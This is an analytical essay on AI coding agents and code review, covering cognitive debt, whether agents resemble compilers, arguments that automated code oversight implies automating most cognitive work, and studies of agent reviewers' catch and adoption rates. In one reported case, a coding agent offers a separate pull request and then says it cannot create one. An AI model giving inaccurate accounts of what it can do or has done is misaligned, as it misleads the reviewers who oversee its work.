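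The main example in Storey's *How Generative and Agentic AI Shift Concern from Technical Debt to Cognitive Debt* (2026) comes from an entrepreneurship course in which teams of students built software over a semester. One team got stuck in week seven or eight, when even simple changes began to break something unexpected. The students blamed messy code. When Storey questioned them, she found that nobody could explain why the team had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

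One team of students is weak evidence, and Storey does not compare it with teams that wrote all their code by hand. Programmers also worked on code they did not understand long before agents existed, as Naur's compiler shows. In *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, Storey (2026) accepts that the problem is old but argues that AI makes it build up faster. Writing even bad code gives a person a partial understanding of it, which accepting generated code may not.

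Storey agrees with Haldar that nobody ever held a whole large system in mind. She says a team needs only enough understanding, spread among its members, to change the system safely and answer for it. The Claude Code team's claim that nobody needs a complete mental model of its product is therefore consistent with her view. The problem is that when agents write everything, there can be parts of the system that nobody knows, whereas in a team of fifty people who write their own code, at least one person usually knows each part.

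An agent that studies such a part will be better at explaining how it works than why it exists. Suppose an online shop's software refuses orders of more than 50 units. Any competent agent can find the line responsible. But if nobody recorded the reason, the limit could come from a safety law, the size of the delivery van, or a test that someone forgot to remove. The code would be the same in each case, so no agent could find the reason from the code alone. Storey uses a separate term, "intent debt", for goals and reasons that a team never wrote down.

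This part of her argument would hold for any agent. A far more capable one could perhaps have helped the students resume work by figuring out how the parts fitted together and changing them without breaking anything, but it could not have told them which of their forgotten reasons still mattered. A new employee would have had the same problem. The remedy is to record reasons when people make decisions, which doesn't require anyone to read code.

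Responding to Storey's first post, Michael Würsch argued that ordinary engineering discipline, such as clear specifications and thorough tests, should prevent the loss. Storey agrees in principle but thinks the incentives have shifted, because code now takes so little effort to produce that it can change faster than people can understand it. She suggests that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before it ships. At the volumes that Anthropic and Meta report, that would bring back the queue that agent review is supposed to remove. A company would have to merge fewer changes or decide which parts of its system are worth the delay.

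### The check that writing code used to provide

A company that wants its people to understand the code also needs to know whether they do. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Spinellis argues that changing code by hand used to test this. Programmers had to understand unfamiliar code before changing it, and they usually failed if they didn't. Spinellis calls this a control gate built into the process. A reviewer who receives an agent's change with all its tests passing faces no such gate, and can approve the change while sincerely but mistakenly believing that they understand it.

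He describes two psychological tendencies that make it easier to approve generated code that only looks right. One is overconfidence about how things work. In a well-known study, students thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they did, and such overconfidence is greater for explanations than for facts or procedures. The other is the tendency to trust automated recommendations and check less for oneself.

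Writing code never required understanding as strictly as Spinellis suggests. Programmers have long copied solutions from websites without understanding them, or tried one change after another until the tests passed. Reviewers could always approve a colleague's change without following it. But at least the person who wrote the code had usually worked through the problem. If an agent writes the code and a person skims it, perhaps nobody has worked through the problem.

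Teams can restore a step that requires programmers to understand code before accepting it. Litt's quiz is one such step, although an agent writes the questions. The engineer Artie Shevchenko proposes another in InfoQ's *Rigorous Yet Sustainable Human Reviews in the AI Era*. For a complex change, the programmer first writes a rough version by hand and gives it to an agent along with the specification. The agent suggests improvements and fixes, and the programmer reviews each one they want to keep. They still have to review code, but they already know the problem. Shevchenko would also let programmers in small teams merge changes to code they own with only an AI's approval. He wants to protect the author's understanding but is often willing to drop a colleague's review.

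Spinellis explains how people can stop understanding code without noticing. This is a problem as long as people have to catch agents' mistakes. If agents could be trusted to catch those mistakes, a reviewer's false confidence would do little harm by itself, and the case for keeping human review would depend on what other reasons people have for needing to understand the code.

### Writing code as a way of thinking

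Doug Turnbull, who teaches courses on search software and writes as softwaredoug, thinks programmers should sometimes write the code themselves. He accepts that agents may code better than people, and agents write the vast majority of his own code. But he argues that English is vague for describing computation, and that some design problems become clear only when a person works them out in code. Writing code also shows him where a system is fragile. If he finds it hard to add something without breaking something else, he expects agents to find it hard too.

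He once suggested, half awake, that an agent store some information in the user's browser, although the rest of the system used a central database. The agent did so, and later changes preserved the arrangement. When he finally looked, he estimated that the layers built to protect it had tripled the length of the code. He deleted them and arrived at a better design.

A better agent might have questioned the remark when he made it, so the story is mostly about present agents. His claim about thinking will hold for longer, because a more capable agent doesn't change how a person works out what they want. But people differ in how they work that out. In *Read Less, Steer More*, Edward Yang (ezyang) says that people who can't tell where code should go without typing it should keep typing it, at least at first. He recommends that others direct the agent so closely that it acts as a very fast typist,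 because people don't mind reading code they have just dictated.

In *It Still Takes a Programmer*, Dave Thomas (pragdave) argues that entering code was never the essence of programming. He compares a programmer to a book editor, who organises, cuts and polishes other people's half-formed ideas. He still thinks the work needs a person, but for a different reason from Turnbull. He says AI reasons well about one part of a program but loses track of the whole. This reason would no longer hold if agents could keep track of the whole program.

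Turnbull makes a good case for letting programmers write code when it helps them think. Requiring every programmer to write some would need evidence that this benefit is common, and he offers only his own experience. Sketches, working prototypes and conversations with an agent may help other people think in the same way.

### Whether agents are like compilers

Some people reject all these arguments by comparing AI agents to compilers, a comparison Haldar makes with reservations. They argue that programmers stopped reading machine code decades ago and software did not suffer. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), from the software security firm Trail of Bits, reports that several people made a version of this argument at a conference for AI engineers. Some programmers once resisted the language C because it gave them less control than lower-level code, and according to this argument,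 today's doubters are making the same mistake.

The comparison between agents and compilers fails because the rules of a programming language define what each statement does, and a compiler has to preserve that meaning. If a program adds two numbers and the machine code does something else, the compiler has a bug. An instruction like "Fix the authentication bug" has no such definition, so an agent has to decide which bug the person means, what would count as fixed, and which attacks the result must withstand.

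Trail of Bits, like Osmani, stresses that a model may give different answers to the same request. That matters for testing, but the root of the problem is that many different programs can satisfy one English description, as zby points out in *Agentic systems interpret underspecified instructions*. Even a model that always gave the same answer would be choosing one of those programs, and the person could not tell from the description which one they would get.

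The examples from Trail of Bits are less convincing than its argument. In one, three leading models translated a C function that adds one to a number into Python, and none mentioned that the two languages treat very large numbers differently. But C leaves the result undefined when the number grows too large, so the Python version matches the original wherever C defines a result. In the other, Claude tried to fix a crash in a tool called Vendetect by rewriting a function that worked, which left the tool with no output. The crash came from two files whose names differed only in a capital letter. But the existing tests failed on Claude's change, so a process that required them to pass would have blocked it.

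There is firmer evidence that models make silent choices. In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) repeatedly gave three models from 2025 the same short programming tasks and compared how the resulting programs behaved. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed numbers with text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the hidden tests expected the largest whole number. On a standard set of beginners' problems, models settled on a single wrong behaviour in about 10% of tasks. When the descriptions were deliberately unclear, the rate could rise above 50%. Because a model made the same choice each time, asking again and comparing the answers did not reveal the error.

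These were small tasks, and the models had to answer from the description alone. An agent working in a real codebase can look there for clues or ask the person what they meant, and newer models may do both better. But when two readings are equally sensible, even a perfect agent has to ask or guess, so agents will always differ from compilers in this way. Turnbull's comparison with a new intern is closer, and so is a comparison with a contractor, whose clients often buy software without reading its code.

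A client can't leave the contractor to guess and never look at the result. With the mixed list, someone could discover the agent's choice by running the program once, without reading the code. Other choices are harder to see from outside. A program that keeps customers' data after they close their accounts looks the same to them as one that erases it, and a person who never thinks to ask will find out only if someone examines the code or the database.

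## The argument from code review to most cognitive work

If agents could oversee code well enough for people to stop, some think it would show that machines can do most other work that people do by thinking, from accounting to research. The reasoning is scattered over forecasts, company announcements and online debates, but the pieces fit together like this:

1. To oversee code, a reviewer must grasp what someone intended, foresee how the program could fail, judge its design, and know when to ask for help.
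2. Agents can do all of this reliably.
3. Other cognitive work calls on the same abilities.
4. Overseeing AI is the main job that forecasts leave to people.

Therefore, most cognitive work could run without people.

The first three premises suggest that agents could do the work. The fourth rules out the usual fallback of keeping people on to supervise them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has come close to asserting the second premise. In January 2026 he said that within six to twelve months models could do "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do, as Small (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers*. But his evidence was that some of his engineers let the model write the code and then edit it. Editing the model's code is a form of oversight, so in his example people were still overseeing the code.

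People who accept the conclusion differ about what connects code to everything else.

### Programming as a test of general intelligence

Some people believe software engineering is so varied that only a generally intelligent machine could do all of it. Reflection AI, a company that builds coding agents, takes this view in *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025). It claims that the breakthroughs needed for autonomous coding "extend naturally to broader categories of computer work". It plans to build a superintelligent coding system and then use it as the blueprint for all other work on computers.

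Reflection AI gives little argument for "naturally", and its founders' own history provides evidence both for and against it. One of them helped create AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players but could do nothing else. Successors built on AlphaGo's method learned chess and video games. But those games all have fixed rules and a score, which most office work lacks.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) make a more careful case in *How to fully automate software engineering*. They run Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces for training AI models and says its long-term aim is to automate "all valuable work in the economy". They point out that engineers also plan features, decide what a project should include and coordinate with other teams. To remove the need for anyone with engineering expertise, an AI would have to take on "nearly every responsibility a human could carry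 out at a computer". They therefore expect software engineering to be one of the first white-collar jobs that AI partly automates and one of the last it fully automates.

If the standard is doing everything an engineer does, the inference from software to other work is almost certainly sound, but it gives no early warning. A machine that met this standard could do most other computer work, and would probably be doing much of it already. An agent that approves routine pull requests falls far short of it. People who use this argument sometimes rely on the demanding standard to connect software to other jobs, then on the modest one when they say that agents have already met the standard.

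Chess gives a reason to doubt the modest standard. Good human players need foresight, memory and imagination, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 relied mainly on searching through enormous numbers of positions, and it could not do other cognitive work. An agent might likewise find bugs by methods that are of little use to a manager or a lawyer.

### A route through AI research

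Another version of the argument starts with AI research. Building AI models involves a lot of programming, so agents that can program without supervision might automate much of that research. The better models that result could then learn everything else. This version doesn't depend on programming being similar to other work.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides this outlook into three claims. Within a few years, AI will probably do most of the work of building better AI, and progress will speed up dramatically. That faster progress will soon produce systems far more capable than the best people at virtually every cognitive task. Those systems will then transform the world very quickly, perhaps by packing a century of technological progress into a decade. Williams notes that each claim combines a direction with a speed, so a person can accept the direction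 but doubt the speed.

The argument about cognitive work depends only on the first two claims. It also holds even if agents make more mistakes than the other versions allow, because a laboratory can throw away a failed experiment and lose little more than computing time. Agents that miss too many bugs to look after a payment system might still speed up research. The dangerous bugs would be those that made an experiment appear to have worked when it hadn't.

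Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, disputes that automating research would lead to automating everything else. In a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he said that "recursive self-improvement", or AI building its successors, covers very different achievements. At one extreme, a model suggests small changes to its own design and a computer tests them, much as older software has done for years. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. Narayanan expects near-term self-improvement to help most with qualities a computer can measure, such as a model's speed. A laboratory could make great progress on those without producing a model with good judgment about a company's strategy.

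He also points out that medical treatments need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years however clever the researchers are. That is a good reason to doubt that diseases will soon disappear, but a weaker reason to think that people will keep the cognitive work, since a machine could design a trial and analyse the results even if patients took just as long to recover.

### The last human job

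The third version begins with the common forecast that people will move from doing work to managing machines that do it. If agents can also do the managing, people will have no work left to move into. People often make this argument, but nobody seems to have stated it carefully. Erdil and colleagues come closest when they write that displaced engineers could take up oversight and planning "until these responsibilities can be automated too". They don't show that success at overseeing code would let agents take over those responsibilities.

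The last human task is important because, while it remains, growth in the total amount of work can sustain demand for human labour. If people still do a share *s* of each piece of work, and the total amount of work grows by a factor of *g*, the demand for human labour is *s × g* times what it was before. If AI does 90% of every job and the amount of work grows tenfold, people have as much to do as before. If AI does 99%, the work has to grow a hundredfold. If AI does all of it, demand for human labour is zero however much the work grows.

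Optimists about jobs rely on *g*. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly supposes that AI makes programmers ten times as productive but creates twenty times as many uses for software, in which case the world would need twice as many programmers. Fortune (2026) reports that by May 2026 even Amodei, who had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, was citing the Jevons paradox, in which total consumption of a resource can rise when people use it more efficiently.

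Such reassurance depends on people keeping some share of each job. If that share is oversight, evidence that agents can oversee code is important. But a small *s* could be a problem even if it never reaches zero. If one person could supervise the work that a thousand used to do, people would still be necessary, but most of the thousand would need other jobs unless demand grew enormously.

### People at the controls

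The best-known case that people will keep a large share of the work comes from Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control. They expect "a greater and greater proportion" of people's jobs to consist of controlling AI. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan predicted that most tasks would eventually be about specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

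One of their reasons is that new technology changes an economy only after people build products around it, learn to use them and reorganise their work. When factory owners first replaced steam engines with electric motors, they kept the old layouts and gained little. Narayanan says it took 40 years to learn to arrange factories around the assembly line, which electricity made possible by delivering power wherever a machine needed it.

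Narayanan applies similar reasoning to software. Engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then deliver it, which includes testing it, maintaining it and understanding it well enough to answer for it. In his keynote, he says writing and debugging make up perhaps a third of the work. Even if that third took no time, the other two-thirds would remain, so each engineer could produce at most one and a half times as much. He compares the engineer to a crane operator, who stays in control while the machine does the lifting.

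He also doubts that agents are reliable enough to work alone. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of its tasks, or it might have a 30% chance of failing at any of them. In the first case, a company could automate the tasks on which the agent always succeeds, but in the second, it would have to check everything the agent did. Narayanan's team measured whether agents gave consistent results, coped with small changes in their surroundings, correctly judged whether they had succeeded, and failed in ways that people could repair. Across models released over about two years, accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Accurate self-assessment is especially important for Monperrus's proposal, which relies on agents to report when they are unsure.

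The obvious objection is that controlling AI is itself cognitive work. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that people turned to work that used their brains when machines replaced muscles, and asks what they will turn to when machines replace brains. A crane needs an operator to see where a beam should go, but a coding agent already does some of its operator's thinking. The MIT Industrial Performance Center (2026) describes supervisory work with generative AI as needing higher skill and more engagement. That suggests people will have demanding work for now, but also that this work is skilled thinking, which AI developers are trying to automate.

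The objection is strongest against Narayanan's claim that AI is not reducing the work of delivering software. On the Claude Code team, agents already do most of the testing and most of the reading before release. That is one team at a company that makes coding agents, but it shows some of the delivery work can shrink too.

Narayanan and Kapoor have a reply, because their essay is partly a recommendation. Narayanan says that a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people would be dystopian even if the AI did what its makers intended. In a guide to the essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI systems. A law that requires a doctor to sign a prescription is one such limit, and a better model wouldn't remove it. This is a good reason to expect people to keep some jobs even if machines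 could do them, but it doesn't show that machines couldn't. In a business without such laws, competition may limit how long a company can keep people in charge.

Even a critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, considers the pair closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. The pair themselves write in the guide that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

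### Two meanings of "oversight"

The numbered argument has a gap that doesn't depend on any forecast. The first premise is about the ability to find defects and judge changes. The fourth also covers authority, which training can't give an agent because people have to grant it.

Researchers who study human oversight count both. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites an argument by Sterz and colleagues that an overseer is effective only with the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and suitable intentions. A company could give an agent the power to block a change, as Cloudflare has. An agent might be better informed than a busy engineer, and it doesn't get bored. Suitable intentions are harder to establish, and a high score for finding bugs is poor evidence of them.

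Being in charge is not enough for effective oversight either. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) criticises the belief that putting a person in the loop achieves oversight. Its example is an announcement in which OpenAI tells customers they are always in control because its agent asks permission before doing anything important. This makes customers responsible whether or not they know enough to refuse. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses a better standard, which counts oversight as effective if it makes harm rarer or less severe. A person who approves everything does not meet that standard, even if they are formally in charge.

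A weaker form of the argument still holds. If agents have the abilities, companies could give them the work of oversight while a few people kept the authority. The phrase "without people" would be false, since someone would still write the rules and answer for the results. But a manager who answers for ten thousand changes a day spends almost no time on each, so the hours people work could fall almost as far as the original conclusion implies.

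### Work that is hard to check

The third premise, that other work uses the same abilities, is weakest where nobody can easily tell good work from bad. Developers train agents partly by having them attempt tasks and rewarding success, which requires a way to grade each attempt. Erdil and colleagues say grading is easy when the agent only has to make a pull request pass a thorough set of tests. It is much harder to grade whether an agent understood a customer who had only a vague idea of what they wanted, whether its code will be easy to maintain, or whether it avoided early decisions that would severely restrict the team's options later.

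All of those are part of software engineering, so the job includes both checkable and uncheckable work. The parts of code oversight most like a lawyer's or a manager's work are the hardest to grade. Finding a crash is little evidence that an agent could advise on a merger. Reliably predicting which features a team will regret in three years would be much better evidence, but the team might have to wait three years to check the predictions.

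In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The experiment tests current agents at one demanding job, and they plan to repeat it with newer models. Ordinary office tasks may be easier. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* reports that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on a wide-ranging test of such tasks, although AI's economic effects remained muted.

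### If people must stay for code

Some people argue in the opposite direction, that if code still needs human supervision despite being unusually easy to test and undo, medicine and law surely will too. Narayanan calls software engineering a good leading indicator for other work because programmers adopted coding agents so quickly.

Refuting the original argument doesn't establish the reverse argument. Even if success with code would have shown that agents could do all other work, agents that fail with code might still be able to do some of it. The reverse argument depends on code being at least as easy for agents as other work, while the original depends on code being at least as hard. Both premises can be true only if all the work is equally hard for agents, which it plainly isn't.

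Code may be easier to test and undo than most work, but in other ways it is harder to oversee. A large system may have millions of lines that depend on each other, and one careless line can let an attacker into all of it. If an agent mistranslates a sentence in a letter, the damage is usually limited to that letter. People might therefore have to supervise a bank's software long after they stop checking most of its correspondence. Erdil and colleagues expect a similar order, with complete automation of software engineering coming near the end.

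It also depends on what people are needed for. In *No, LLM is not going to replace software engineers, here's why*, a programmer with two decades of experience argues that no model can do without information about what its users want. Someone who asks for a login page has not said whether the button should be blue, which shade of blue, or how the page should confirm who is logging in. Choosing between eight equally likely designs takes three bits of information, or three yes-or-no answers, because 2³ = 8. A more capable model can guess better from what most people like, but if a customer's wishes are unusual, somebody has to supply the missing answers.

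The programmer concludes that engineers will stay because someone must discover and check these requirements. But the information has to come from customers, and an agent could ask them. Software could still depend on people to say what they need, even if hardly anyone had a job making it.

If people were still needed as engineers, the implications for other work would depend on why they were needed. If agents couldn't keep a large design coherent, that would be a good reason to expect trouble in other big, long-lived undertakings, such as a country's tax code, but not in short, self-contained tasks.

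### The questions that divide them

Evidence can't settle whether anyone ought to let software hire and fire people. But much of the disagreement is about facts:

- **How many serious defects do reviewing agents miss, and do they know when they are unsure?** If they are often wrong and confident, agents can't decide when to call a person.
- **Do the agents that write code and the agents that review it make the same mistakes?** If they do, adding more reviewers of the same kind will help much less than their number suggests.
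- **Can agents work out what people want when nobody has written it down?** They would also have to notice when the tests measure the wrong thing. Otherwise, people will still have to check the specification, even if they never read the code.
- **Can agents keep a large system well designed through years of changes?** Those who say people must understand the code expect the design to decay. Their opponents expect agents to repair it, or to rebuild the system when necessary.
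- **Do abilities that agents learn on checkable work carry over to work that is hard to check?** The claim that programming shows general intelligence depends heavily on the answer.
- **If agents do most AI research, will new models improve in judgment as well as in speed and test scores?** If they do, AI could take over other work even if today's coding skills don't carry over to it.
- **How small will the human share of each job become, and how fast will demand for the work grow?** Laws and habits may hold up the change for decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, or competition may push companies to hand over authority much sooner.

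## What agent reviewers catch and miss

Most of the public evidence about reviewing agents comes from open-source projects on GitHub, where anyone can read the pull requests and the comments on them. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found fewer than 100 cases of agents reviewing each other's code there in the first quarter of 2025 and about 80,000 in the third.

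Researchers identified 2.83 million agent-written pull requests from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. Agents reviewed 248,641 of them, or 8.8%. The same product, most often GitHub's Copilot, wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 pull requests. A different product reviewed the code in 45,269. These counts overlap because a few thousand pull requests had both kinds of review.

These counts are lower bounds. The researchers accepted a pull request as an agent's work only if its text carried the product's signature or it came from an account that the vendor controls. This rule excluded 38% of the candidates. In nearly all of those, the only sign of an agent was the branch name, which any user can choose. Pull requests with no trace of an agent never became candidates, and the data leave out private repositories, where most companies keep their code. The true share could be higher or lower than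 8.8%, because the researchers missed both pull requests and reviews. They also had no data on human reviews, so people may have read many of the 248,641 too.

### One review, five scores

Researchers have scored agent reviewers in several ways, which can give conflicting results for the same review. Suppose a change to an online shop's code contains five bugs. An agent posts five suggestions, but only two address real bugs and the other three are mistaken. The author accepts the agent's fix for one bug, writes a different fix for the other, ignores the three mistaken suggestions and merges the change. Engineers fix a third bug in a later change, and nobody ever notices the last two.

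The agent caught 40% of the bugs, and 60% of its comments were false alarms. The author adopted 20% of its suggestions. The merge rate was 100% and the revert rate was zero, so someone who looked only at reverts would see no sign of the missed bugs or false alarms.

Only the catch rate and the false-alarm rate describe how well the agent reviews code. They are the hardest to obtain, because someone has to know about all five bugs. Researchers who study public projects usually don't know about every bug, so they count what people did with the comments or what happened to the change.

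### What people do with the comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared human and agent reviewers in 278,790 conversations from 300 active open-source projects, up to November 2025. Each conversation began with a comment on particular lines of code. Over 95% of the agents' comments were about defects or possible improvements. People also often commented on improvements, but 31% of their comments on code written by other people were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something.

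Some comments included replacement code that the author could use directly. The researchers counted a replacement as adopted if the project merged a later edit to the same lines that was closer to the replacement than to the original code.

| Subject of the suggestion | Made by people | Adopted | Made by agents | Adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving the code | 20,166 | 59.2% | 53,501 | 16.8% |
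| Fixing a defect | 616 | 53.7% | 33,019 | 16.7% |
| All suggestions | 25,673 | 56.5% | 88,011 | 16.6% |

Authors were more than three times as likely to adopt a suggestion from a person as one from an agent. But agents made so many more suggestions that the totals were almost equal, with about 14,600 adopted from agents and 14,500 from people. For defects, authors adopted about 5,500 suggestions from agents and only 330 from people. That comparison probably overstates the agents' advantage, because a person can describe a defect in words and leave the author to write the fix, which would not count as an adopted suggestion. Still, the agents found thousands of problems that authors thought worth fixing. Their low adoption rate mainly reflects how many suggestions people had to read to find the good ones.

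Some agent suggestions that nobody adopted had presumably still identified real problems. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted suggestions that had received a reply. In 28.7% the code was incorrect, and in 16.4% the change was unnecessary or the author had already dealt with the issue. But in 24.0% the author fixed the problem in another way.

*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied replies to CodeRabbit, a widely used reviewing agent, in 239 projects up to September 2025. Of the 31,073 comments that drew a reply, developers accepted 36.4%, rejected 56.3% and discussed the rest without settling them. They rejected as invalid 35.8% of the comments about how the code functioned, as opposed to its style or structure. This is a rough false-alarm rate for comments that people answered.

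But CodeRabbit had posted 332,693 comments in those projects, and more than 90% of them got no reply. Dividing the rejections by all the comments lowers the rejection rate from 56% to about 5%. Neither percentage measures how many comments were wrong, because a developer can fix a bug without replying or ignore a bad comment without objecting. The very low error rate that Anthropic reports for its own reviewer has the same weakness, so these figures can't show which tool raises fewer false alarms.

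People miss or ignore real problems too. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT review 179 pull requests that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT raised many issues that the human reviewers had not, and about 40% of these were meaningful. Someone would have had to read and dismiss the other 60%.

All the agents in the two large comment studies date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of the underlying models. Lin and colleagues found that acceptance of CodeRabbit's comments rose during their study, so today's agents are probably better. The evidence also includes few cases of one agent reviewing another's code. Of the 155,397 conversations that agents began in the study by Zhong and colleagues, only 928 concerned code submitted under an agent's name, and in 94% of those the agent was reviewing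 its own work. The adoption figures therefore describe almost entirely how agents review code that people submitted, although some of those people may have used AI to write it.

In the same study, people's reviews of agents' code had 11.8% more comments than reviews of code written by people. In one, a coding agent offered to move part of its change into a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create pull requests. The extra discussion may mean that agents respond badly to criticism, or that people question agents' code more carefully. By contrast, at least 85% of the reviews that agents started ended with the agent's first comment.

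### When comments become noise

If most comments are unhelpful, people may stop reading them and miss the useful ones. In *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) examined 7,416 comments by reviewing bots on 4,532 pull requests from coding agents. Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to merge, and the comments on them were less relevant on average.

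Both relationships were weak, with correlations of about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match. A complicated change could easily attract more comments and take longer, even if the comments caused no delay. GPT-5.1 scored each comment's relevance, though the researchers first checked its scores against human ratings of 200 comments.

Atlassian, which sells a reviewing agent, says that unfiltered comments from language models can be noisy, nit-picky or factually wrong, and it uses a trained filter to remove bad ones. Lin and colleagues found that even small models could learn to predict which CodeRabbit comments developers would reject, though far from perfectly. Such a filter saves people time, but it will sometimes discard a comment about a real bug. Because it learns from which comments developers accepted, it will also learn to hide the kinds of problems they tend to dismiss wrongly.

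### Merge rates

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) tested vendors' claims that agents can handle most reviews without people. Among agent-written pull requests that had received comments but no formal approval or request for changes, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 with comments only from reviewing agents and 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from people. The researchers concluded that agents should assist human reviewers and not replace them.

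The merge rates don't support that advice, though it may still be good. People who run a project are more likely to comment on a change they want than on one they plan to ignore. A pull request with no human comments may therefore go unmerged because nobody was interested, however good the agent's review was.

The researchers blamed noise for many of the failures. They searched the comments on the 98 unmerged, agent-reviewed pull requests for words associated with serious problems, such as crashes and security faults. In 60.2% of the pull requests, fewer than about a third of the comments contained any of these words. But the researchers didn't analyse merged pull requests, so they can't say whether those had less noise. The reviewer most often counted as an agent, on 36 of the 98, was GitHub's security scanner, which isn't a general code reviewer.

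Even a rejection by a person can be weak evidence about the code's quality. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the history of 353 rejected pull requests from coding agents. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as code that didn't pass its tests. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplicating other work or sitting inactive for too long, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Merge rates are therefore a poor guide to how well an agent writes code, and a worse guide to how well an agent reviews it.

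### Faster decisions

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that, among cases with usable timestamps, the first agent review typically arrived within five minutes. Whether the whole review finishes sooner depends on what people do next.

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), who also ran the 300-project comparison, followed 207 projects from May 2022 to February 2026. They divided 1.02 million pull requests into three periods: before AI reviewers arrived, after language models began commenting, and after agents began commenting. In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, review time per thousand lines of code fell from 8.5 days in the first period to 6.0 in the last. In projects that barely used language models but then adopted agents quickly, it fell from 10.4 days to 5.9. Projects that had language models reviewing most changes early on saw no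 significant improvement, but they were already the fastest, at 5.4 days.

Dividing review time by the length of the change makes these numbers hard to interpret. If changes become twice as long and reviews take the same number of days, time per line halves. In the two groups that sped up, agents did tend to take part in reviews of larger changes. But at least some of the improvement is probably real, because reviews that an agent began, or that involved several agents, were also less likely to last more than two days, even after the researchers controlled for the type of change and other factors.

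The researchers found no matching gain in quality, but they measured quality by warning signs in the review process, not by counting bugs. One sign was a single reviewer handling at least half of an author's changes, which can narrow the range of opinions the author gets. It appeared in 16% of human-only reviews and 53% of those involving agents, and it accounts for most of the difference in warning signs between the two groups. If a team sets an agent to review everything, the agent will trigger this warning however good its reviews are. The study therefore gives little reason to think agents made reviews worse, but it also gives no evidence that they caught more bugs.

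In some of the faster reviews, an agent typically summarised the change, and then a person added one short comment. In one case the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. The researchers see the agent's summary as a useful starting point for a reviewer. It may be, but this kind of review also looks like the empty approval that Monperrus warned about.

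Useful review comments can still slow a team down. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied a company whose developers accepted 73.8% of an AI reviewer's comments. After the company introduced the reviewer, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. That was an early tool, but any reviewer that finds more real problems gives developers more to fix. Atlassian, by contrast, reports that pull requests took 30.8% less time with its own agent. It says it compared pull requests that the agent resolved with those that people resolved, so the saving may partly reflect which ones the agent could resolve.

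### Reviewing code with known problems

To measure how much reviewers miss, researchers need a list of the problems there were to find. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) builds one from DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks with hidden reference solutions. Three coding agents attempted every task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, compared each attempt with the reference solution and wrote the comments a good reviewer should make, 882 in total across 339 attempts. Reviewing agents, also running GPT-5.6 Sol, then looked for problems without seeing the reference solutions.

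Reviewers given only the finished change and the rest of the codebase found 23.0% of the listed problems on average. When they also had the coding agent's working record, including its messages, commands and test results, the average rose only to 25.9%, and it fell in two of the six combinations of coding agent and reviewing tool. The reviewers opened about a tenth of the record.

Reviewers did better with help in using the record. In the best method, the reviewer first turned it into a list of questions, each linked to the evidence behind it, and then checked them against the code. This raised the average to 30.4%. The average was 29.0% with a simpler method, which gave the reviewer only the messages, without the commands and their results.

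The record can help by giving the reviewer a specific claim to test. In one case, an agent was extending cattrs, a Python library that converts raw data into structured objects and lets programmers replace the standard conversion with their own. The agent wrote in its record that its new feature would still use these custom conversions. To test this, the reviewer set up a custom conversion that always returned 999 and ran the new feature on the number 1. The feature returned 1, which looked normal but showed that it had ignored the custom conversion.

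The most serious problems were the 51 that explained why an attempt had failed its task's tests. Reviewers caught 22.9% of them from the finished change alone and 40.4% with the question list, which was the best method.

Part of the improvement may come from knowing the task. The working record included the task description, but Luo and colleagues didn't give that description to the reviewers who saw only the finished change. Reviewers who don't know what the author was supposed to build will miss things, and human reviewers normally get at least a short description. The 23.0% therefore probably understates what these agents could do in an ordinary review.

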